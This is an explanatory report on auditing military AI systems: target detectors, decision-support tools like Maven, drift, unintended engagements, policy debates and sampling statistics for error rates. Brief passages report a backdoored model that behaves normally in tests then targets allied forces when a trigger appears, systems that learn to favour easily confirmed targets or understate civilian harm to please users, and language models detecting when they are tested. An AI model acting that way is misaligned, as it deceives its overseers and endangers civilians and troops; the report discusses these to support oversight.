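# Continuous auditing and cross-validation of military AI systems

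## What is audited and what counts as an unintended action

Continuous auditing of military AI means repeatedly examining a system in service against criteria set in advance. The auditors are people who neither built the system nor run it. Armed forces use AI to search imagery, propose targets, plan operations and steer weapons. These systems can make errors from the day they enter service, or start making them later, when the enemy repaints its trucks or a contractor updates the software. Auditors look for these errors in the system's records, often by cross-checking an output against a second sensor, model, data source or person. They hope to find errors before they lead to an action that nobody intended.

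### Three kinds of system

The easiest output to audit comes from models that find objects in images, because each label is either right or wrong. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at a time when its drones collected far more video than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven's computer-vision models search live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each potential target on the user's screen. A human analyst then reviews the label.

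Other systems select or engage targets by themselves, and a shot cannot be undone. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun long used on US warships, automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming anti-ship missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Neither definition mentions AI. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 paper from an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, notes that only some autonomous systems contain AI.

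A weapon's hardware alone does not determine which label fits. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) uses this case to argue that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. An auditor therefore has to examine how a unit actually uses the weapon, because the manufacturer's specification is a poor guide to that.

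A decision-support system analyses data and recommends courses of action to military staff. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built around Maven's detections and many other data feeds. A user can pick a detected target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Palantir has added language models and software for building AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory. CSIS reports that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

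Recommendations are much harder to mark right or wrong than bounding boxes. Two competent officers can disagree about which of two strike options should have ranked first, and a sound plan can fail through bad luck. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) add in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that some of the questions commanders ask these systems, such as where the enemy will move next, can't be answered with certainty however much data is available.

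### When an action is unintended

The US military calls the worst outcome an "unintended engagement", which is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, whatever the cause. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department of Defense directive that defines the term lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. The department wants unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels" while the force still carries out its mission, so somebody has to decide what level is acceptable before an auditor can say whether a system meets it.

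That term covers only the use of force, but much can go wrong before anyone fires. A surveillance drone may follow the wrong convoy for a day, or an AI agent may send ammunition to the wrong depot. The wider term "unintended action" covers anything a system does, or causes people to do, that its commanders and operators did not intend.

US policy already reaches this far on paper. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for military AI:

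1. Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
2. Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
3. Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
4. Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and faces testing within those uses for its whole life.
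5. Governable: the system fulfils its intended function, people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and they can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The wording of the last principle changed before adoption. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed "human or automated" disengagement and had singled out escalatory behaviour. The adopted text drops both phrases and replaces the board's "harm or disruption" with the broader "consequences", so it covers the wandering drone and the misplaced ammunition. It also requires detection to come first, because someone must notice unintended behaviour before anyone can switch off the system for it.

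Recognizing an unintended action requires a record of what people intended, which can be hard to establish. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks and had no link to it during flight, and that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He asks, "Who intended those deaths?", since the operators chose a category of target and no particular victim.

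For a criminal court that is a hard question. An auditor has an easier one, at least here: if the operators wanted the tanks, the deaths were unintended, whoever bears the blame. The difficult case would be a drone that hit a propane tank its operators would have spared, say one beside a crowded shelter. The tank fits the category. Whether the strike was unintended then depends on the limits the operators set before launch, and if they recorded none, an auditor has nothing to hold the strike against. (Unintended and unlawful are also separate matters. Commanders can fully intend an unlawful attack.)

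### How a wrong recommendation passes through a person

Having a human make the decision, a common reassurance about decision-support systems, may guarantee little. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask a system for targets, and it combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and a commander and a military lawyer weigh them, so people decide at every stage. Suppose the top entry is a clinic that the system has labelled a headquarters. The analyst chooses a weapon suited to a headquarters, the lawyer assesses an attack on a headquarters, and the commander approves one. All of them may do their jobs well, and the clinic is still hit, as it would be if an autonomous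 weapon had made the same mistake.

Time pressure makes it worse because staff have little time to verify anything independently. Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, also makes it worse.

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, shows how hard it can be even to establish where such an error began. A US missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, and reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and the role of AI was unresolved.

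There is more agreement about the data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) recounts that preliminary findings from the military investigation pointed to outdated targeting information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that US records classed the building as a naval facility and that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen. According to Semafor, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer had to compare new images with old ones to notice these changes.

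If those accounts are right, an auditor who tested only Maven's models could have passed all of them and missed the fault. An audit should cover the whole chain: the model, the data that feeds it, the screen that presents the result, and the people who approve it.

### Testing, monitoring, auditing

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose an army buys a detector that marks military vehicles in drone video.

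Before the detector enters service, the army's testers park tanks, army trucks, buses and decoys on a range, fly drones over them, and score the boxes the detector draws. This is called test and evaluation, and the testers repeat it when the software changes. They learn how the detector performs in the conditions they thought to arrange.

Once an image-labelling system is in service, monitoring software continuously counts the boxes it draws per hour, measures the brightness of the images and tracks how often analysts reject a label. Monitoring costs little, but it doesn't show whether the system is working correctly. If the number of boxes doubles overnight, the software raises an alert, but the cause may be an enemy brigade or tractors on the roads at harvest time.

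In an audit, someone from outside the unit and the contractor takes the records, finds out what was on the road, and decides whether the detector still meets its criterion.

"Cross-validation" has two meanings that are easily confused here. In statistics, it means testing a model on data held back from its training. The contractor might divide its labelled pictures into five parts, train the detector on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. A good score suggests that the detector has learned to recognise vehicles and has not just memorised pictures. But all five parts come from the same collection, so if that collection shows only dry summer fields, the score doesn't measure how well the detector works in snow. The second meaning matters for a system in service. It is checking an output against another source, such as a thermal camera, a different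 model or an analyst who knows the area.

### Being wrong, and becoming wrong

Ground truth is what was really there. If the detector marks a vehicle and the ground truth is a school bus, that is a false alarm. If the detector draws no box around a tank in plain view, that is a miss. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they set the detector to mark only what it scores as near-certain, it will mark fewer buses but overlook more tanks. A criterion that limits only one kind of error is therefore easy to meet, but it has little value because a false alarm may lead to a strike on passengers and a miss may leave troops facing a tank they did not know about.

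Drift is a change over time that makes earlier test results unreliable, and it can enter in three places.

The inputs may change. In winter, for example, a detector may receive images of snow-covered fields that were not in its training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings from above. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different.

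The correct label for an image may change while the images stay the same. Suppose the enemy sells its old green trucks to farmers. The detector still marks them as enemy trucks, which is now wrong. Monitoring the images will not catch this error because the trucks look the same as before.

The system itself may also change. A contractor's update can make the detector treat the same picture differently. With language models, the change can be large and hard to see from outside. Anthropic's model Claude powered the Maven Smart System's language functions. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CSIS explains that this requires vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work, a step Anthropic has challenged in court. Palantir says its software can run on different models. After a swap, a user could be working with a different model behind the same screen.

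### One audit cycle

The hypothetical detector has been in service for six months. Before the army fielded it, its commander and the auditor agreed on a criterion that it must meet in each setting where the army uses it. At most one box in twenty may hold something other than a military vehicle, and the detector may miss at most one visible military vehicle in ten.

Auditing starts with records. The army stores the video, the detector's boxes, the time and place, the software version, and what the analyst did with each box. Without the software version, nobody can tell whether a change in the results came from the detector or from the world. Records are harder to collect from weapons that fly with little or no data link, which may leave behind few operator logs or video feeds (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

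An auditor cannot check every image. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The auditor therefore draws a random sample, because a unit that picks its own examples will tend to pick good ones. The sample includes frames in which the detector drew no box, where most misses occur. It also includes enough winter flights to judge them separately.

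Next the auditor determines what the frames actually show. Two analysts label them without seeing the detector's boxes, which might sway them. The auditor compares their labels with other evidence, such as a satellite image from the same hour or a report from troops who drove down the road. Some frames remain unclear, and the auditor lists these separately because counting them as correct would overstate the detector's accuracy.

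The auditor then compares the results with the criterion. Over bare ground, 6 boxes out of 150 are wrong, which is within the limit. Over snow, 18 out of 50 are wrong, which exceeds it, and nearly all of those were drawn around farm trucks. Misses are within the limit in both settings. The auditor also traces the 18 false alarms through the records. Analysts rejected 15 and accepted 3, and one of those 3 led a crew to track a farmer for an afternoon, which was an unintended action even though nobody fired.

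The auditor reports what they examined, what the detector got wrong and which frames remain unresolved. The report goes to the contractor and the commander, who has the power to stop the detector's use over snow the same day.

Restricting the detector in this way is the quickest response. The commander can ban its use over snow, or allow it there only when a thermal camera confirms the detection. Repair takes longer because the contractor has to add winter pictures and retrain the model. The result is in effect a new detector, so the testers have to test it again over bare ground too, where the old one worked. If the errors had appeared in every setting, or if nobody could explain them, it would be sensible to withdraw the detector altogether. If the detector stays in use, recording continues, and the auditor draws the next sample on the scheduled date, or sooner if the contractor ships another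 version or the army moves the detector to a new front.

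## Three views of what audits can do

The army in the example flew its detector for six months before anyone established that it mistook farm trucks for military vehicles over snow. People who study military AI would draw different lessons from this. Some would say the army should have checked the detector over snow before relying on it there, and should have to keep checking it for as long as it is in service. Others would point out that only winter flights could reveal the fault, and would ask why the fix took more than a week. Still others might accept a detector whose labels an analyst reviews, but would not let such a model choose what to fire at, however many samples an auditor checks.

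Most of the people and institutions below hold a milder version of one of these positions, and a few combine parts of two.

### Audit as a condition of use

The US military has long tested equipment in two stages. Developmental testers check that a system meets its design requirements. Operational testers then check, in the field and with ordinary troops, whether it is useful in combat. The results can stand for years for equipment that changes little, such as a howitzer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalls that even large software systems used to get a block of upgrades only every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of tests. He warns that AI may need updates in "hours and days" and will become outdated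 without them.

The argument for continuous auditing is that a pass loses its value once the system changes. Its fullest statement is *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The study recommended that the Air Force make a "radical shift" towards testing throughout design, deployment and upkeep, and that fielded systems carry instruments to record how their performance changes.

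The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force) explains in a later chapter that engineers usually train a model, test it and deploy it, after which it learns nothing by itself. The study's summary does refer to fielded systems that keep learning from data, but the trouble has two other causes. First, as with the detector, engineers must test the model again each time they retrain it. Second, the data a model receives in combat are messy. Sensors break and links drop out, and researchers do not understand well how models behave when this happens. The failures often look strange to a person.

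Some faults may escape every test before deployment. An attacker can tamper with a model so that its behaviour changes only when a trigger appears, such as a painted symbol. The committee warns that the best test methods may miss the trigger until the enemy uses it. In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that performs normally in tests and then targets allied forces. This risk is a good reason to monitor systems in service but a weaker one for periodic audits, because a model whose fault stays dormant in tests will also pass an audit unless the auditor's sample happens to include the trigger.

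In *Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, a federal committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, predicts that the Pentagon's habit of testing at procurement milestones will fail for AI in a fast-changing environment. But the board thinks how often to test should depend on the system. Software that recognises tanks and other major equipment seldom needs an update, and the board considers today's testing generally adequate for it. Jammers against roadside bombs must be adapted within days or hours when bomb-makers change their designs, so most of the testing has to be automated, with a human tester reviewing the overall results. Electronic-warfare systems that adapt to enemy signals during a fight leave no time for a human tester. For these, the board wants testers to check limits on inputs and outputs in advance, and wants the system to alert its operators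 when it meets data unlike its training data.

The concession about tanks depends on the board's assumptions that the enemy's major equipment and the army's own sensors change slowly, and that training data exist for different environments, with and without objects that could confuse the software. An army can no longer rely on these assumptions if it adds light trucks to its list of targets or fits its drones with a cheaper camera.

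Many decision-support systems reach commanders without ever having had a convincing test. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational combat models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. Language models add to the problem because companies market them as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that can identify units, analyse intelligence and send commands to a drone. Unless someone specifies which of these tasks have been tested, operators are likely to use the system for the untested ones too.

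For this reason *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that much of the checking should be of the people who use the software rather than the software itself. Commanders would decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a system. Operators involved in lethal operations would take exams. Each unit would need regular certification, and an officer in the unit would record the system's flaws and the users' mistakes, much as safety officers already record accidents. This comes closest to making audit a condition of use, since a unit without a current certificate would presumably have to stop using the system.

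Rosen and Anderson-Samways want records that an auditor could use, including the model's reasoning in readable form. Some of the failures they describe would be hard to catch without such records. A system might learn to rank easily confirmed, low-value targets first because training rewarded this, or it might understate civilian harm because its users prefer low estimates. Each recommendation could look reasonable on its own, and only comparing many recommendations with what happened afterwards would reveal the pattern. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models, but without records nobody can tell how common they are in military service.

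These authors mostly write about testing, certification and monitoring, and they would leave much of that work to the armed forces themselves. It would be a true audit only if an outsider did the judging. They also leave open what requirements an AI system should be tested against and how much testing is enough. The National Academies committee calls the first question a "fundamental and persistent challenge" and says the second depends on the context, including the urgency and the risk that users will accept. This gap matters because a condition of use is hard to enforce if nobody can state it.

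### Field quickly and correct in use

By contrast, the AI strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent to senior commanders on 9 January 2026 treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Hegseth judges that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He therefore accepts some added risk of unintended actions in exchange for speed, but sets no limit on it.

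The department's chief digital and AI office must therefore arrange with vendors to get the newest models into military use within 30 days of their public release, and meeting that deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

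Hegseth expects the software to be corrected as it is used. Operators would get it early, developers would gather their feedback "within days not years", and updates would go out faster than the enemy can adapt.

Delay does have drawbacks. CSET reports that, with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in a US Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If that is roughly right, each month of testing delays that benefit for other headquarters by a month. The harm is clearer with the jammer, because an update can't protect anyone from bombs while it is still being tested.

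Use in real conditions also reveals things that simulations miss. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an AI program that easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. Engineers then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation were often the reason the pilots switched it off. Project Maven's team first fielded a minimal version of each model, and the National Academies credit user feedback with much of the later improvement.

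The advocates of continuous testing also see problems with the old procedures. The same committee expects unnecessary delays if the Air Force writes requirements for AI as it does for hardware, and it heard of a case in which a late flight test held up the tests of the AI on board. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will get "bogged down in process" by testing personnel software like a weapon. The two camps agree on much, including the need for data from operations, but they disagree about whether to keep a system out of use until someone has shown that it works well enough or to use it until someone shows that it doesn't.

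That puts a heavy load on feedback, and feedback is uneven. Soldiers find out quickly when a jammer fails, because the bomb goes off. They may never find out that a building they struck was the wrong one, particularly if the system's own records label it a headquarters. The measures of success that Hegseth orders won't necessarily help. They cover the speed of deployment, the length of the operational cycle, how much people use a system, and its effect on the mission, and future money is to depend mainly on usage and effect. "Mission impact" might capture some errors. A system that produces wrong targets quickly, for many users, could still do well on the rest. (The dogfighting program is also an awkward example for this side, since the realistic data came from a test with a pilot ready to take over. Nobody had to send it into combat.)

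The 30-day deadline also means that auditors who examine a system every six months, as with the detector, could spend weeks on a model that the unit has already replaced.

Five months later the President signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also applies to the intelligence agencies. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial and open-source AI, assurance, and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under assurance, they must use testing and other measures to make sure their AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct the system as needed, which is close to the purpose of continuous auditing.

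Two of its orders could help auditors directly. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to protect troops from a vendor that cuts them off, but auditors would also learn from it when a model had changed. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence also had 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, including methods for checking systems after they enter service.

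In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) consider the removal of barriers to speed long overdue, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI systems it can now adopt. On 1 May the department went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight. It did not add laboratories, evaluators or lawyers to match, and it had cut staff at its main operational test office the year before. In its January strategy, the department promised first demonstrations of its priority projects by July. Kane and Chaudhry write that by mid-August it had missed the date and said nothing about the projects' status.

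They also fault Memorandum 11 for naming no office to carry out assurance and directing no money to it. That is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum names the officials who must write the test methods. But it assigns no specific office to apply those methods to systems in use, and even its planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

The missing capacity matters because models differ widely in how often they err. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do far better. But the Pentagon now wants to swap models freely behind the same screen, and a user may not know whether the replacement errs more or less often than the old one. Kane and Chaudhry fear that staff will trust articulate recommendations too much, and also that they will bypass models whose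 weaknesses nobody has mapped. Both could happen, because people who have never seen a model's errors measured have no good way to judge when to rely on it.

The missed deadline is weaker evidence, because demonstrations run late for many reasons and some results may be secret. But it leaves the public with little information for judging whether rapid correction works as Hegseth describes.

### Uses that no audit can make acceptable

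An auditor's sample shows how a system behaved in past cases. A commander who relies on that sample has to assume that future cases will be similar enough. Several organisations and researchers doubt that this assumption holds for some uses of machine learning in war.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to study decision-support systems. In its observations on the study, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC warns that machine learning is more prone to unpredictable failure than older software, with "error modes that are impossible to anticipate in testing". One such error can pass through every later step of an analysis. An enemy's deliberate deception can also quickly make training data obsolete.

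Repeated testing may even hide the problem. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. After each trial the engineers adjust the model, and the next trial goes better. Each adjustment also fits the model more closely to Europe, so it may be getting worse in the tropics, where nobody has tested it. Auditors who drew all their samples from the European trials would report steady progress. Audits in varied places would reduce the danger, though an army can't hold one in a country it has not yet fought in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that these models are partly opaque, so auditors may not be able to tell with much confidence why one chose a target.

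The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, objects instead that it sees no evidence that AI-enabled military systems meet even rudimentary principles of safety engineering. Those principles require engineers to state what a system is for and which risks are tolerable, and then to produce evidence that it stays within them. According to the institute, companies keep their methods secret and armed forces classify how they use the product, so only the providers see the evaluations. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to generate targets in Gaza. The institute finds strong support for a moratorium on military uses of AI, but only "until and unless" rigorous evidence provides sufficient assurance. In principle, audits with full access could therefore justify lifting the moratorium.

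In the ICRC's view, the law of war requires people to decide whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. They bear the responsibility for that judgement and cannot transfer it to a program, even if an audit finds that the program makes no errors. The ICRC does not want to ban decision support, and it accepts that software can help commanders to weigh all the available information, as the law requires. It asks that users be able to check an output against another source and have time to think before they act, and an auditor could verify both conditions.

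Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight, rather than a general ban, for any system that needs machine learning to function, carries the risks particular to machine learning, and helps to select targets or apply force, including systems that only advise. Of the three, only the AI Now Institute supports a general halt, and only a conditional one. All three believe that some uses should wait for proof of a kind that current audits cannot provide.

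Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers the loss of communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs an operator becomes useless when the enemy jams its link. But jamming also means that nobody can call back an autonomous drone that picks the wrong target. The group therefore wants developers to demonstrate robustness and human oversight before they win a contract. It argues that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed by the time it reaches the troops. For example, auditors will have no logs to read if the designers didn't include logging.

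One objection is that this standard would rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Phalanx is one, and Americans for Responsible Innovation also lists the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and the Harpy, an Israeli drone of the 1980s that homes in on radars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that critics consider the US definition of autonomous weapons so broad that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They and the advocacy group both answer that the older weapons behave predictably. Engineers wrote the rules and can trace which one fired after an accident.

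The National Academies committee points out that most trained models are deterministic too, so the same input produces the same output. But nobody can tell in advance which inputs will produce a bad one. Predictability is also not enough by itself. A simple contact mine is perfectly predictable, but it will sink a ferry as readily as a warship, so navies have to limit where they lay mines and warn shipping. Perhaps armies could restrict some AI weapons in the same way, allowing them only over open sea or in areas without civilians, where even a strange error would do little harm. This works less well for a weapon whose purpose is to tell soldiers from civilians in a town.

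The same reply applies to people, since nobody can inspect an analyst's brain, and tired analysts mistake trucks for rocket launchers. The Maven team had no formal performance requirements for its models, so it compared them with the existing methods, which didn't use AI. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists, people may die if armed forces refuse to use it until someone can explain it. But a fault in a model recurs wherever a copy of it runs, while an analyst's mistake usually affects only that analyst's work. People can also be held responsible for what they did, which is central to the ICRC's position. Comparing people with machines requires error rates for both on the same task, and armed forces seldom publish either.

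### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many wrong strikes a faster army is worth, or whether a machine should ever settle a legal question. Evidence can't settle those. A good deal of the rest turns on questions of fact and practice:

1. How often is a system in use wrong? Hegseth's strategy depends on learning about errors, including those that no operator noticed. Certification depends on a figure to hold against a limit.
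2. Can anyone detect drift before it causes harm? With early warning, an army could field a new model within 30 days and still withdraw it in time. If the first sign of trouble is a strike on the wrong building, the case for waiting is much stronger.
3. Do cross-checks fail together? The ICRC wants users to be able to compare an output with another source. That helps little if both sources make the same mistake.
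4. Can a check stop an action in time? The Defense Science Board's electronic-warfare example leaves no room for a human check during the fight, and a drone without a link is beyond recall. Such systems need limits that work without anyone's help, or commanders have to restrict where they use them.
5. What do auditors need to see? The AI Now Institute's objection would lose much of its force if outsiders could examine the models, the data and the records of use. Companies and armed forces both have reasons to refuse.
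6. Which standards should an audit apply? Testers still struggle to say what an AI system must achieve, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive any rule that Congress has not put into law.
7. Who can audit independently? Shanahan has suggested putting qualified AI testers in the units themselves, since sending every update to a central test site would take too long in a war. Such testers would be quick and would know the system well, but they would work alongside the people who want to keep using it.

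## Measuring how often a system in use is wrong

A factory inspector can find a production line's error rate by measuring parts from it. In a war, auditors may learn whether an AI system marked things correctly only months later, for only some of the cases, or never.

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, but the score is a poor substitute for measuring how often the model is wrong. In 2021 the US Air Force tried an experimental target-recognition program that was right about 25 percent of the time while its confidence stood at 90 percent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the result, attributed it to training on the wrong data. An auditor can test the scores by checking how many of the outputs scored at 90 percent were right, but someone has to find the correct answers first.

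### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a detector has marked 40,000 vehicles since the last audit. The auditor picks 300 of the marks at random and finds out what each one really was. If all 300 are right, the true error rate is unlikely to exceed 1 percent, though it may not be zero. At an error rate of exactly 1 percent, each pick would have a 99 percent chance of being right, so the chance of all 300 being right would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. At any higher error rate, that chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore put the true rate below about 1 percent "with 95 percent confidence". When a sample contains no errors, they can estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases checked.

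If 30 of the 300 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6.6 and 13.4 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The margin is almost the same whether the 300 come from 40,000 marks or 4 million.

In the audit of the army's vehicle detector, 18 of 50 boxes over snow were wrong. That is 36 percent, so the detector clearly failed there, even with a margin of error of 13 points, because the limit was 5 percent. Over bare ground it passed, with 6 wrong boxes out of 150, or 4 percent. But the true rate there could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.5 percent, so the detector may well be over the limit. The auditor would need roughly 1,500 boxes to tell a rate of 4 percent from one of 5. The commander and the auditor should have agreed beforehand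 whether just the estimate or the whole range had to fall under the limit.

The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors on the 300 boxes are independent. In drone video they seldom are, because one farm truck can appear in hundreds of consecutive frames, and a detector that mislabels it in one frame will probably mislabel it in most of the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of boxes taken from each flight and r is how strongly errors within a flight are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 10 boxes from each of 30 flights and an r of 0.5, the 300 boxes give only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3.4 points to about 8. The auditor would get a smaller margin by taking one box from each of 300 flights.

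### The targets nobody flagged

An auditor who checks only the boxes a detector has drawn can find false alarms but not missed targets. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) distinguishes precision, the share of labelled items that deserve the label, from recall, the share of items deserving the label that get it. The auditor can measure precision by checking a sample of boxes. To measure recall, the auditor must also search the places where the detector marked nothing, and real targets are rare there.

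Suppose drones photograph 100,000 patches of ground, each with room for one vehicle. The detector marks 1,000 patches, and 900 of those hold a military vehicle. One in 1,000 of the 99,000 unmarked patches also holds one, so the detector misses 99 of the 999 military vehicles, or about one in ten. An auditor who draws 300 unmarked patches at random will find 0.3 missed vehicles on average, and about three times in four will find none. If the sample contains none, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the unmarked patches hold a vehicle. That limit is 990 vehicles, more than the 900 the detector found, so the auditor still can't tell whether the detector misses none of the vehicles or more than half.

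Stratified sampling makes better use of the same effort. The auditor divides the unmarked patches into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the group's size. Suppose 2,000 patches scored just below the threshold for a box and contain 80 of the 99 missed vehicles. A sample of 300 from this group would contain about 12 of them, which gives a usable estimate of 80 misses in the group, with a range of roughly 40 to 140. The other 97,000 patches remain a problem, because a tank under a good camouflage net may score close to zero, and the auditor is no more likely to find it than before.

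For those vehicles, it may be better for the auditor to start with the tanks that troops report having encountered, then check whether the detector had marked them beforehand. This can include even well-hidden vehicles, although it over-represents the ones near the army's own troops.

Average accuracy can be misleading. A detector could be right about 97 percent of vehicles but wrong about most school buses, because buses are too rare in any one sample to affect the average much. *Left shifting* recommends measuring accuracy for individual sub-classes and comparing training data with data from the place where the system will operate. Measuring each sub-class separately takes more checks. For example, 300 checks for each of six kinds of vehicle add up to 1,800.

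### Planted cases and silent running

An army can also create test cases with known answers. It can park its own trucks under nets along a route its drones already fly, or mix old pictures with verified contents in with new ones. If the detector overlooks 12 of 100 planted vehicles, it misses about 12 percent of vehicles like those, and nobody has to search 99,000 patches to find that out. Airport security uses a similar method when software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

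Auditors could plant test records as well as test vehicles. After the Minab strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An auditor could estimate the error rate of these checks by inserting out-of-date records of buildings whose use has verifiably changed, such as a barracks that is now a school, and counting how many produce a warning.

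Planted cases cover only what the testers thought to plant. If testers plant a false target in a live targeting system, someone must reliably remove it before a crew acts on it, or the audit itself will cause an unintended action. Some language models released in 2026 also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which is a reason to audit their ordinary use as well.

When a contractor delivers a new version, the army can run it alongside the old one on the same live video and show analysts only the old version's boxes. To compare how many errors the two make, the auditor needs to check only the patches on which they disagree, because where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 1,500 patches, and in a random sample of 300 of those, the new version is right on 200 and the old version on 100. The new version then makes about 500 fewer errors overall.

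Running a new version silently alongside the current one would suit the Pentagon's plan to field new models within 30 days of release, since the comparison could run during those weeks. But the auditor learns only which version makes fewer errors, and both could still make many. Silent running also cannot show how analysts would react to the new version's boxes, because they never see them. It works much less well for recommendations, where two versions can disagree without either being wrong.

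### The check on Lavender

The fullest public account of a military sampling check concerns Lavender, one of the programs Israel reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the program rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The article relies on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war.

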